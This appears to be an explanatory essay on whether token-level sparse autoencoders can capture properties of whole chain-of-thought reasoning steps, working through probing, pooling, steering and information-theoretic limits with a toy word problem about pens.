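# Can token-level sparse autoencoders capture properties of whole reasoning steps?

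## Sparse autoencoders and reasoning steps

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list it has learned. Researchers hope that each entry will match something a person can recognise, such as an apostrophe or a legal citation. Most SAEs for language models take a snapshot at each token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. But a model that solves a problem in writing produces whole sentences of reasoning, and some properties of a sentence, such as whether it is correct or drops the earlier plan, don't belong to any single token. Researchers can test whether token-level SAEs capture these properties anyway.

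Take a small word problem. A box holds 12 pens. Ana buys 5 boxes and gives away 18 pens. How many does she have left? A model might answer in two steps:

- Step 1: "5 boxes hold 5 × 12 = 60 pens."
- Step 2: "After giving away 18, she has 60 − 18 = 42."

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

If every word, number and sign counts as one token, step 1 has ten tokens and step 2 has thirteen. For each token, the model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model), and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

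Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer's output as the previous vector plus the outputs of two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The activation after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

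The MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At the token "60" in step 1, an attention head computes a weight for each position up to that point, forms a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at "60". The activation there can therefore encode not only the number but also that it came from 5 × 12, that it counts pens, and that Ana is about to give some away. By the full stop of step 2, the activation can contain some information about the whole problem and both steps. So although a token-level SAE reconstructs one token's vector at a time, that vector may contain a lot of information about the earlier text.

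Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "After", the first word of step 2, cannot include information from the written "42", because the model has not generated that token yet. It may, however, reflect any computation the model has already done towards producing "42".

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Call the activation x. The encoder of a plain SAE turns it into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

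z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one direction of the dictionary, and each entry of z gives the strength of one direction. A feature is such an entry with its direction. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths in the code, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the residual streams of two small Pythia models. It simplifies the method by using the transposed decoder as the encoder, so the same direction both detects a feature and adds it to the reconstruction.

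With that simplification and no offsets, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has four directions, and the activation at "60" is x = (−1.8, 1, −2.4). The meanings in the table are invented.

| Direction | Meaning | Product with x | Code after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | a person's name | −1.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | a number | 1 | 1 |
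| (0, 0, 1) | a verb | −2.4 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | result of a multiplication | 3 | 3 |

The code is (0, 1, 0, 3). Decoding gives 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 3 × (−0.6, 0, −0.8) = (−1.8, 1, −2.4), which equals x, so the reconstruction error is zero. The sparsity term is 4λ. Someone who knew only the code would describe the token as "a number, and the result of a multiplication", which is a fair description.

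Real dictionaries are far larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on activations of GPT-4. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual number of active features per token. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 8,192 features on mathematical text and obtains one sparse code for each token of the solutions. Step 1 of the pen problem would become ten such codes, and nothing in the SAE would mark them as belonging together.

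Several variants of the SAE recur in experiments on reasoning. They differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- **ReLU.** The plain version above. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are really present.
- **TopK.** Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code. With k = 1 the toy code becomes (0, 0, 0, 3), the "number" feature vanishes, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.
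- **BatchTopK.** The budget applies to a batch of tokens together, so a complicated token can take more features and a simple one fewer, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes. When the SAE is in use, a fixed threshold replaces the competition within the batch.
- **Matryoshka.** Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This keeps early features general, where an ordinary large SAE may learn a feature for female names that fails on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature has taken over that case.

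The usual explanation for why a sparse code should be readable is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few features are present at any one token, they rarely interfere with each other, and a search for the few directions that explain each activation may recover the model's own features instead of arbitrary mixtures of them.

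The toy dictionary has the same problem because it has four directions in three dimensions. If "a person's name" and "result of a multiplication" both occur at one token with strength 3, their directions partly cancel and x becomes (1.2, 0, −2.4). The encoder then returns 1.2 for each feature, instead of the 3 it would return if they occurred at separate tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, with two features in one dimension. A purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rare.

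As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A finding about a feature in one SAE may therefore not replicate in another.

### Does the model still work on the reconstruction?

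A small squared error does not guarantee that the SAE has kept the information the model uses. Researchers therefore run a substitution test, in which they replace the activation at one layer with x̂ as the model processes text, then let the remaining layers run. They measure how well the model still predicts each next token with cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

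*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes these measurements for nine models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had a loss of 2.725 nats (units of natural logarithm) on its own activations and 0.089 nats more on a standard SAE's reconstructions. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token therefore dropped from about 6.6% to 6.0%. Across all nine models, the extra loss ranged from 0.080 to 0.238 nats.

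Many papers convert such losses into a score called loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's ordinary loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction costs nothing, and 0 that it is no better than wiping the activation out.

This score makes mediocre reconstructions look good because it compares them with wiping out the residual stream, which badly damages the model. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions had the loss expected of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A high score is also weak evidence that the individual features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose decoder directions could move only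 slightly from random starting values closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on the substitution test, and sometimes beat them. The score is even weaker evidence about reasoning steps, because it averages over all next tokens and may barely change if the SAE loses the information that distinguishes a wrong step from a right one.

### Chains of thought, and where to cut them

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on its way to an answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt contains a few worked solutions to imitate. Others soon found that telling a model to think step by step could be enough, and developers have since trained models to write long chains unprompted. A common test is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like the one about Ana's pens.

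A chain of thought is a continuous sequence of tokens, which researchers divide into steps, usually with a simple rule. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train SSAE, an autoencoder that reconstructs whole steps, on texts split at natural boundaries such as punctuation or line breaks. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use sentences. They consider single tokens too fine and paragraphs too coarse, and they cite earlier evidence that individual sentences in a chain of thought have distinct functions.

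These conventions are reasonable, but the choice between them changes which properties of a step can be studied. Splitting the pen solution at sentence ends gives two steps. Splitting it at commas as well breaks step 2 into "After giving away 18," and "she has 60 − 18 = 42.", which makes three steps. The last step then begins with "she" instead of "After", and the middle one contains no claim that could be correct or incorrect. If the solution is split only at blank lines, all of it may count as a single step. A careless rule will also split a number at its decimal point. So when two experiments disagree about whether a feature predicts the length of a step, it is worth checking first whether they define a step the same way.

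### Probes, pooling and steering

To find out whether activations or codes contain information about a property, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or regressor, to predict the property from them. To probe for the correctness of a step, they would collect many steps, some right and some wrong (such as step 2 ending in "= 32"), label them, and fit a weight for each entry of the code so that the weighted sum predicts the label. Probing is older than SAEs, and early studies used it to look for sentence length, among other properties.

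Karvonen and colleagues train k-sparse probes on only the k SAE features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. With k = 1, this tests whether the SAE has a single feature for the concept. A probe trained on all the features tests whether the information is present in any combination the probe can use. Even if either probe succeeds, the model itself may not use that information. A probe may also fail because of its own limitations or too little training data, even when the information is present.

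Another difficulty is that a probe takes one vector as input, while a step has a code for each token, perhaps ten or thirteen in all. Combining them into one vector is called pooling. The experimenter can add the vectors, average them, keep the largest value of each entry, or train a small network to combine them. Keeping only the last token's vector takes less computation, but it assumes that attention has already gathered the information from the other tokens. Yang and colleagues test their token-level SAE baselines in two ways, with the last token's code and with an aggregate over the tokens.

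The SAE's description of a step also depends on whether pooling happens before or after the encoder. Venhoff and colleagues average the activations of a sentence, then encode the average. In the toy dictionary, suppose one token has "a person's name" at strength 3 and the next has "result of a multiplication" at strength 3. Averaging their two codes gives 1.5 for each feature, but encoding their averaged activation gives 0.6 for each, because the two directions partly cancel in the average.

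Because steering changes the model's activations, it can provide causal evidence that a probe cannot. The experimenter adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction while the model writes, then observes how the output changes. If adding a supposed "check the result" direction makes the model recheck 60 − 18, that is evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour.

A method closely related to steering copies feature values from one run into another. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) gave two Pythia models GSM8K problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. They took SAE codes at the final token and copied selected features from the runs with examples into the runs without them. This made the correct answer significantly more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.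 A comparison with randomly chosen features suggested that the useful information was spread widely over the code rather than confined to the few features that differed most between the runs.

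## Which properties belong to a step, and what it means to capture one

Step 2 of the pen problem, "After giving away 18, she has 60 − 18 = 42.", is thirteen tokens long and begins with "After". It is correct, it follows from step 1, and its role is to compute the answer. Researchers establish these facts in different ways, and some are fixed much earlier in the text than others.

### Surface, judged and functional properties

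A step's length in tokens and its first token are surface properties, which a program can read off the text once the tokenization and step boundaries are fixed. Yang and colleagues group them under the name "planning horizon". That name is an interpretation, because a step has both properties whether or not the model planned them.

Correctness and logical fit are judged properties, because they require an assessment of what the step says. Yang and colleagues define fit, which they call logicality, as the tie between a step and its history regardless of whether the step is correct. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, split such judgements more finely, into four criteria:

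- Groundedness: the step agrees with the question. "5 boxes hold 5 × 10 = 50 pens" fails, because a box holds 12.
- Validity: the step contains no error of inference. "60 − 18 = 32" fails.
- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this one relies on. If someone deletes step 1, the 60 in step 2 comes from nowhere, although the step is still valid.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer. "18 pens would fill one and a half boxes" is true and doesn't help.

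A step that people call correct is usually both grounded and valid. Logicality is closest to coherence, which Lee and Hockenmaier consider the most subjective of the four properties because annotators disagree about which obvious steps a solution may skip.

The source of the labels matters too. Yang and colleagues check the numbers in GSM8K steps with a program, but for the harder MATH-500 problems they use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit checks over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. A probe trained on a model's judgements learns to predict those judgements, including the mistaken ones. The final answer cannot replace a label on each step, because a flawed solution can still reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which the rate of flawed solutions with correct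 answers reached 51.8%.

Functional properties concern what a step does in the solution. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses a language model to assign each sentence to one of eight categories: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and giving the final answer. Step 1 is a computation. "Check: 42 + 18 = 60." would be checking, and "Wait, did she give the pens away first?" would be managing uncertainty. Step 2 both computes and gives the answer, so a single label leaves out one of its functions. Venhoff and colleagues use a small SAE to find categories instead of choosing them in advance. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories the SAE found matched a label written by a person.

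### When the text settles each property

An activation reflects only the text so far, so it can contain only a record of what that text has already settled about a step or a forecast of what is likely to come. In step 2, the information changes from forecast to record at different points for different properties.

| Position | Already settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop before step 2 (the delimiter) | The model's probabilities for the first token | First token, length, function, correctness |
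| "After" | First token | Length, correctness and most of the function |
| Second "18" | At least ten tokens; a subtraction with the right numbers | The result, the exact length |
| Final full stop | Length, function, correctness, fit with step 1 | Whether the whole solution ends well |

A step can go wrong partway through, but we can't tell that it is correct until the model has written its last number. If the model had written "60 − 12", the step would have gone wrong at the "12", and every later activation could have contained a record of the error. In the correct step, the activation at the second "18" may already contain the number 42, but the model could still write "32".

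The position of a probe therefore affects what its result shows. A probe that predicts the length of step 2 from the step's final full stop may be using a record of what has already been written, whereas one that predicts it from the delimiter before the step must be using a forecast. Studies of planning look for this second kind of result. The forecast cannot be more accurate than that of an ideal predictor given the question, step 1 and unlimited computing time.

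Some properties depend on what comes after the step. Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by having the model write 100 continuations that include the sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second group, they keep only the continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original, then compare the two groups' distributions of final answers. In 20 solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, planning and backtracking sentences affected the final answer more than computations did. In principle, the text up to the end of the sentence determines this importance, because it concerns what the model would write on average, but that text does not determine how this particular solution will end.

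### The first token and its distribution

The same distinction applies to a step's first token. At the delimiter, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "After" 0.5, "She" 0.3 and "Then" 0.2, and draws "After" at random. The model has computed the probabilities before the draw, but the first token isn't determined until the draw happens.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, shows the difference. It is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor still has to choose between. With these probabilities, even a perfect predictor at the delimiter has a perplexity of about 2.8. A predictor that receives a vector computed after the word "After" could reach 1, because the vector may contain the word. Its low perplexity would not show that the model was confident about how to begin.

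Yang and colleagues blur this distinction by writing of predicting the first token's distribution in one place and the first token itself in another. They also describe its perplexity as a measure of the model's confidence, but SSAE's encoder receives the finished step, including its first token. If the model always picks its most probable token, the distribution determines the choice, so the two quantities nearly coincide. They can differ greatly if someone else wrote the text, because the distribution at the delimiter is then only the model's guess about that writer's next token.

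### Four senses of "capture"

Someone who claims that SAE features capture the correctness of a step could mean any of four things:

- Present: the codes contain information about correctness, whether or not anyone can extract it.
- Readable: a probe of a stated kind and size can predict correctness from the codes.
- Tracked: a single feature rises and falls with correctness.
- Causal: changing that feature while the model writes changes whether the step is correct.

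Information can be present even if a given probe can't read it. Suppose one feature is active when a step subtracts, and another when the problem requires subtraction. The step uses subtraction appropriately if both features are active or neither is. The two features together determine the answer, but a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A small network with one hidden layer can classify all four. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which an intercepted message contains the opponent's plans in cipher, and a reader without enough computing power learns nothing from it.

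A step's properties are almost guaranteed to be present in ordinary activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. So the activation at the final full stop of step 2 in principle identifies the entire text so far, including the length of both steps. But their algorithm for recovering the text needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from a single activation to future work.

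Their proof depends on smooth functions, so it does not extend to SAE codes, where ReLU or TopK sets some values to zero. In the toy dictionary from the pen example, the activations (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.75) both get the code (0, 0, 0, 0.6). If one activation came from a correct step and the other from an incorrect one, the code would not distinguish them.

### Processing cannot add information

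That loss is an instance of a general rule, the data-processing principle: a quantity computed from a vector cannot hold more information about anything than the vector does. Xu and colleagues state it as

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the vector, t is any computation on it, and Y is the property of interest. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An SAE code is computed from an activation, and a pooled code is computed from several SAE codes, so each stage can lose information about correctness but can't add any.

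A probe may still do better on the sparse code than on the dense vector it is computed from. Yang and colleagues' probe predicted step length on GSM8K with an error of 2.10 from SSAE's sparse code and 22.71 from the dense vector. The dense vector must hold at least as much information about length, so the gap shows only that the code is easier for that probe to use. Xu and colleagues describe such cases as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not break the principle, because the processing only makes existing information more usable.

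Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how a probe's loss can be used to tell whether a representation contains information about a property. The amount of that information is at least the uncertainty about the property minus the probe's average loss. If half the steps are correct, the uncertainty about correctness is 1 bit. An average loss of 0.6 bits on a large enough set of new steps then shows that the codes hold at least 0.4 bits of information about correctness. A loss of 1 bit would leave open whether the codes hold any, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

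Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. Others prefer simple probes, because a powerful one may learn the task instead of showing what is easy to read from the representation. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A strong probe is better for showing that information is present, but researchers who claim it is easy to read have to specify the probe.

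Probing results need a baseline. When Pimentel and colleagues probed the language model BERT for parts of speech, its activations gave more information than a control without context in only five of eleven languages. Most of the information came from the words alone. Similarly, if long steps are more often wrong, a probe for correctness might be detecting little more than length.

### Length, the hard case

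Step 1 has ten token-level codes and step 2 has thirteen, so counting the codes gives the exact length of each step. This would work even if every code were zero, because the length comes from the number of codes and the researcher's rule for where a step ends, not from the features.

The full sequence of token-level codes trivially contains a step's length, because the number of codes gives the number of tokens. If an experimenter replaces the sequence with a single vector, such as the last code or an average, that count is lost, and the vector contains information about length only if its values encode it. Even then, there may be no single value that represents length.

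*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied a similar count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to keep track of how many characters it has used since the last line break. A linear probe could read this count from the residual stream after layer 1, explaining 98.5% of its variance (R² = 0.985).

But no single feature tracked the character count over the whole range. In a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a method related to the SAE, the researchers found ten that together covered the range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position more precisely than either did alone. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95%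 of their variance.

Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the part of the activation that encoded the true character count with the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is causal evidence for a group of directions working together, not for any single direction. It may not carry over to the length of a reasoning step, because the character count is needed to place line breaks, while a count of tokens in a sentence has no such obvious use.

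### Tracked, but not causal

Even if an SAE had a perfect length feature, with a strength of 13 at the final full stop of step 2, changing it there could not shorten step 2, because the model would already have written the step. To alter a property of a step, the experimenter must intervene before the model writes the text that determines it. For a later intervention, the test is whether the subsequent text changes as though the property had been different. For example, if a feature marks step 2 as wrong, increasing it might make the model recheck the subtraction.

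Even an early intervention may fail, because a feature can track a property the model does not use. Venhoff and colleagues note that SAEs find directions that explain variance in activations, and that these directions need not be causally important. They therefore train separate vectors for steering.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such a mismatch in an image model that counts objects. They trained probes to read the count from activations at the objects' positions, and also copied those activations between images with different counts. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying could change the answer from one object to two. So a property can have a causal effect even when a simple probe can't read it.

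Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* adds to information and use the condition that an activation that represents a property should also be able to misrepresent it. If an activation marked the incorrect step "60 − 18 = 32" as correct, and the model relied on the 32 because of this, the activation would be misrepresenting the step. An experiment limited to steps the model handles well would miss such cases.

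### What each kind of experiment can test

We can test whether information is present in the codes by looking for different inputs that get the same code, or by trying to recover the text from the codes. A probe tests whether probes of its kind can read the information, and its success on new steps also shows that the information is present. We can test whether a single feature tracks a property by using a k-sparse probe with k = 1, or by plotting the feature's strength against the property.

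Steering and copying activations test whether a property is captured in the causal sense. These tests need a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions, because almost any large enough change can disrupt a model's arithmetic. The substitution test does not show that any particular step property is captured in any of the four senses.

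## Why features trained on single tokens might miss a step, and whether pooling repairs it

A token-level SAE produces thirteen codes for step 2 of the pen problem, one for each token. Yang and colleagues argue that such codes suit words better than steps, and they call the problem a granularity mismatch. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, explain how training could cause it. Together, the three papers suggest an argument in which the first three points below are premises and the fourth is the conclusion:

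1. The training loss scores the reconstruction at each position separately.
2. The SAE can use only a few features at each position, and it uses them for whatever explains most of the activation there, often the current word and the next one.
3. A property of a whole step contributes only a little to the activation at any one position, although it may do so at many positions.
4. Step properties therefore get no feature, or a feature too weak to pass the cut-off below which the SAE sets strengths to zero.

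### The loss looks at one position at a time

For a text of T tokens, the reconstruction part of the loss is

(1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

This formula has no term that compares the code at one token with the code at the next. Shuffling the thirteen activations of step 2 before giving them to the SAE would not change the loss. Der and colleagues conclude that nothing in the training forces the SAE to separate the general character of a text from the details of its words.

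This describes the loss accurately, but attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. An SAE that reconstructed every vector perfectly would keep all of that information, even though the loss scores each position separately. So the first premise is a problem only when combined with the limit on active features.

### How the SAE uses a limited number of features

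Suppose the directions in the dictionary have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Leaving out a feature that an activation contains at strength a then raises the squared error by a². An SAE limited to k features therefore minimizes this error by keeping the k strongest.

A sparsity penalty has a similar effect. For a single feature, the SAE has to choose the strength z that minimises

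(a − z)² + λz

The best choice is z = a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 2, every feature weaker than 1.0 is zero in the code.

Suppose a step has 30 tokens. A "spread" feature has strength 0.4 at every token, while a "concentrated" feature has strength 3 at one token and zero elsewhere. The spread feature has the larger total strength (12 against 3), but leaving it out adds only 30 × 0.4² = 4.8 to the squared error, while leaving out the concentrated feature adds 3² = 9. The SAE would also need a place in all 30 token codes to represent the spread feature, and each place would reduce the error by only 0.16, compared with 9 for the single place the concentrated feature needs.

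Der and colleagues expect the strong features to concern words, because much of a token's activation has to encode the token's place in the text and what comes next. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a clear case in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase, so it tracked the English words rather than their meaning.

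They also found that probes worked better on SAEs with more active features per token, while dictionary size made little difference. This fits the idea that a tight limit on active features loses information, and suggests that enlarging the dictionary would not be enough to recover it.

### Token-level dictionaries do contain abstract features

Even so, not every feature is a word detector. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 65,536 features in a token-level BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. For each feature, a language model judged ten passages from different documents where the feature was strongly active. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 172 features (17.2%) passed, about half the share in an SAE trained on averaged activations. At that rate,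 the full token-level dictionary would still contain about 11,000 such features.

Some of these abstract features may concern whole sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seems to respond to ungrammatical text, in an SAE with a dictionary of about a million features. They tested it on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled for grammaticality. Its value at the last token separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76, and some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. For example, it was active on "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

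Three language models then voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Judged against the majority vote, the single feature was about as accurate overall as a probe on 128 SAE features or one on the raw activations. It was the most accurate of the three on the sentences where the vote disagreed with the CoLA label, so it must have been somewhat less accurate than the probes on the others.

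Grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence, much as correctness is a property of a whole reasoning step. The result is therefore evidence that a token-level SAE can learn a dedicated feature for such a property. It is weaker evidence about properties that spread over many tokens, because the error in "He will can go" lies in two neighbouring words.

The same paper also includes a feature whose value at the last token perfectly separated short texts from the rest of a dataset (AUC 1.000). But each text started at the beginning of the model's input, so the position of its last token was also its length. The feature may track position rather than length. If so, its value at the end of step 2 would not give that step's length, because step 2 begins partway through the solution.

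### Are step properties really weak at every token?

The third premise is more plausible for some properties than for others. Der and colleagues cite evidence that signals of a model's persona spread over many tokens, and signals of a step's tone or function might too. But a step's first token is a single word at a known position. An arithmetic error also has a definite position. If the model writes "60 − 18 = 32", the step goes wrong at "32", and the activation there could contain a strong signal of the error, provided the model has computed that the result is wrong.

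Models may also gather information from a sentence at its final punctuation mark. Der and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that the activation at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence, beyond what other positions contain. They also cite a finding from the same year by Mor Geva and colleagues that when the name of a person or thing spans several tokens, information about it gathers at the last one.

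If the same happens in reasoning, a property that is weak throughout step 2 may be strong at its final full stop. A token-level SAE encodes the full stop like any other token, so it could represent the property there with an ordinary feature. But a summary of a sentence may include its topic and leave out whether its arithmetic is right, so each property has to be tested separately.

A probe at the last token can also succeed by detecting punctuation instead of a property of the whole step. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often, while human-written ones ended in a space more often. A probe on the last token of a reasoning step could use a similar shortcut if, for example, final steps end in a full stop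 and earlier ones in a line break.

### Old information mixed with new

Yang and colleagues also object that a token's code has to represent everything needed to reconstruct its activation, including what the model already knew before the step began. This objection would apply even if every step property had a strong feature. In step 2, the "60" repeats the result of step 1. The code at that token may describe the number, its origin and the fact that it counts pens, none of which is new. Step 2 adds only the subtraction and its result.

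Der and colleagues mention a related criticism by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, who propose splitting an activation into a part predictable from earlier text and a part the current token adds.

A probe can still find new information when it is mixed with old information. If one feature represents "this number comes from step 1" and another represents "this step subtracts", the probe can use the second and ignore the first. The mixture is a bigger problem if old information takes up most of the active features, or if a researcher wants to list what a step adds but has no labels to train a probe.

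Some properties depend on the old information. We can't tell whether step 2 follows from step 1 by looking only at what step 2 adds. Whether step 2 is correct also depends on the context, because "60 − 18 = 42" would be the wrong calculation if Ana had bought 4 boxes.

### Pooling before or after the cut-off

A simple repair might be to pool the thirteen codes of step 2 into one vector. Whether this can work depends on whether the SAE removes small values before or after pooling.

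Until the cut-off, the order makes no difference. The encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds an offset, so the average of its outputs equals its output for the average activation x̄:

(1/T) Σₜ (Exₜ + b) = Ex̄ + b

Any difference between the two orders comes from setting small values to zero. Take the spread and concentrated features again, over 30 tokens. Assume that the encoder measures their strengths exactly, sets those below the cut-off to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged.

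| Procedure | Spread feature (0.4 at 30 tokens) | Concentrated feature (3.0 at one token) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off each token's code at 1.0, then average | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cut off each token's code at 1.0, then take the maximum | 0 | 3.0 |
| Average the activations, with no cut-off | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average the activations, then cut off at 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average the activations, then cut off at 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

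The spread feature falls below 1.0 at every token, so it is zero in all thirty codes. Pooling the codes can't recover it, because the sum, average and maximum of thirty zeros are all zero. Averaging the activations before encoding them preserves the spread feature's strength of 0.4, but reduces the concentrated feature from 3.0 to 0.1.

Averaging first is not enough if the SAE still removes everything below 1.0. The averages need a lower cut-off, which can be reasonable because averaging cancels much of the variation between words. A strength of 0.4 may be weak for a single token but among the strongest in the average. A TopK SAE has no fixed cut-off during training and instead keeps the highest-ranked features. The concentrated feature ranks above the spread one at the token where it is active (3.0 to 0.4), but the spread feature ranks higher in the average (0.4 to 0.1).

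In practice, researchers have to train a new SAE on average activations. Der and colleagues gave the average activations of whole conversation turns to an SAE trained on single tokens. Its squared error was 0.355 of the averages' mean squared length, compared with 0.162 on single tokens. An SAE trained on the averages had an error of 0.097.

The toy example exaggerates how much evidence the cut-off destroys, because a real feature's strength varies from token to token. Suppose the spread feature's strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is 0.4 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. It then exceeds 1.0 at an average of about 3.5 of the 30 tokens when the property is present and about 0.7 when it is absent, so the pooled codes would still contain some evidence of the property. Averaging the strengths before applying the cut-off would give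 much stronger evidence. If the variation is independent between tokens, the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.09, which puts 0.4 more than four standard deviations from zero.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compared probes on the encoder's outputs before and after the cut-off that removes small values. It took the maximum over tokens in both cases and found equal performance, so the cut-off seems to have made little difference in that experiment. But the maximum uses each feature's value at only one token, so it cannot add up small contributions from many tokens. Comparing averages before and after the cut-off would be a better test for features spread this way.

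### What a mean leaves out

The mean of a set of codes does not depend on their order. If codes only identified words, "60 − 18" and "18 − 60" would have the same mean, though only the first gives the number of pens Ana has left. Because activations depend on context, the codes might also include a feature for "the number being subtracted", active at "18" in the first expression and at "60" in the second. But the mean would still show only that both numbers occur and that one of them is being subtracted, not which one, unless the SAE also had a feature for that particular number being subtracted.

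Taking the mean also discards the number of tokens in a step. Suppose step 1 has ten tokens, step 2 has thirteen, and a feature has strength 2.0 at every token. The feature's mean and maximum are both 2.0 in each step. Its sum is 20 for step 1 and 26 for step 2, and dividing by 2.0 recovers each step's length exactly.

The mean can still depend on step length. If a feature for the final full stop has strength 3.0 and is active exactly once per step, its mean is 3.0/T, which is 0.30 for step 1 and about 0.23 for step 2. A probe that can compute a reciprocal could recover the length from this mean, while a linear probe could only approximate it. If the SAE encodes the averaged activation instead, the cut-off may remove this small value.

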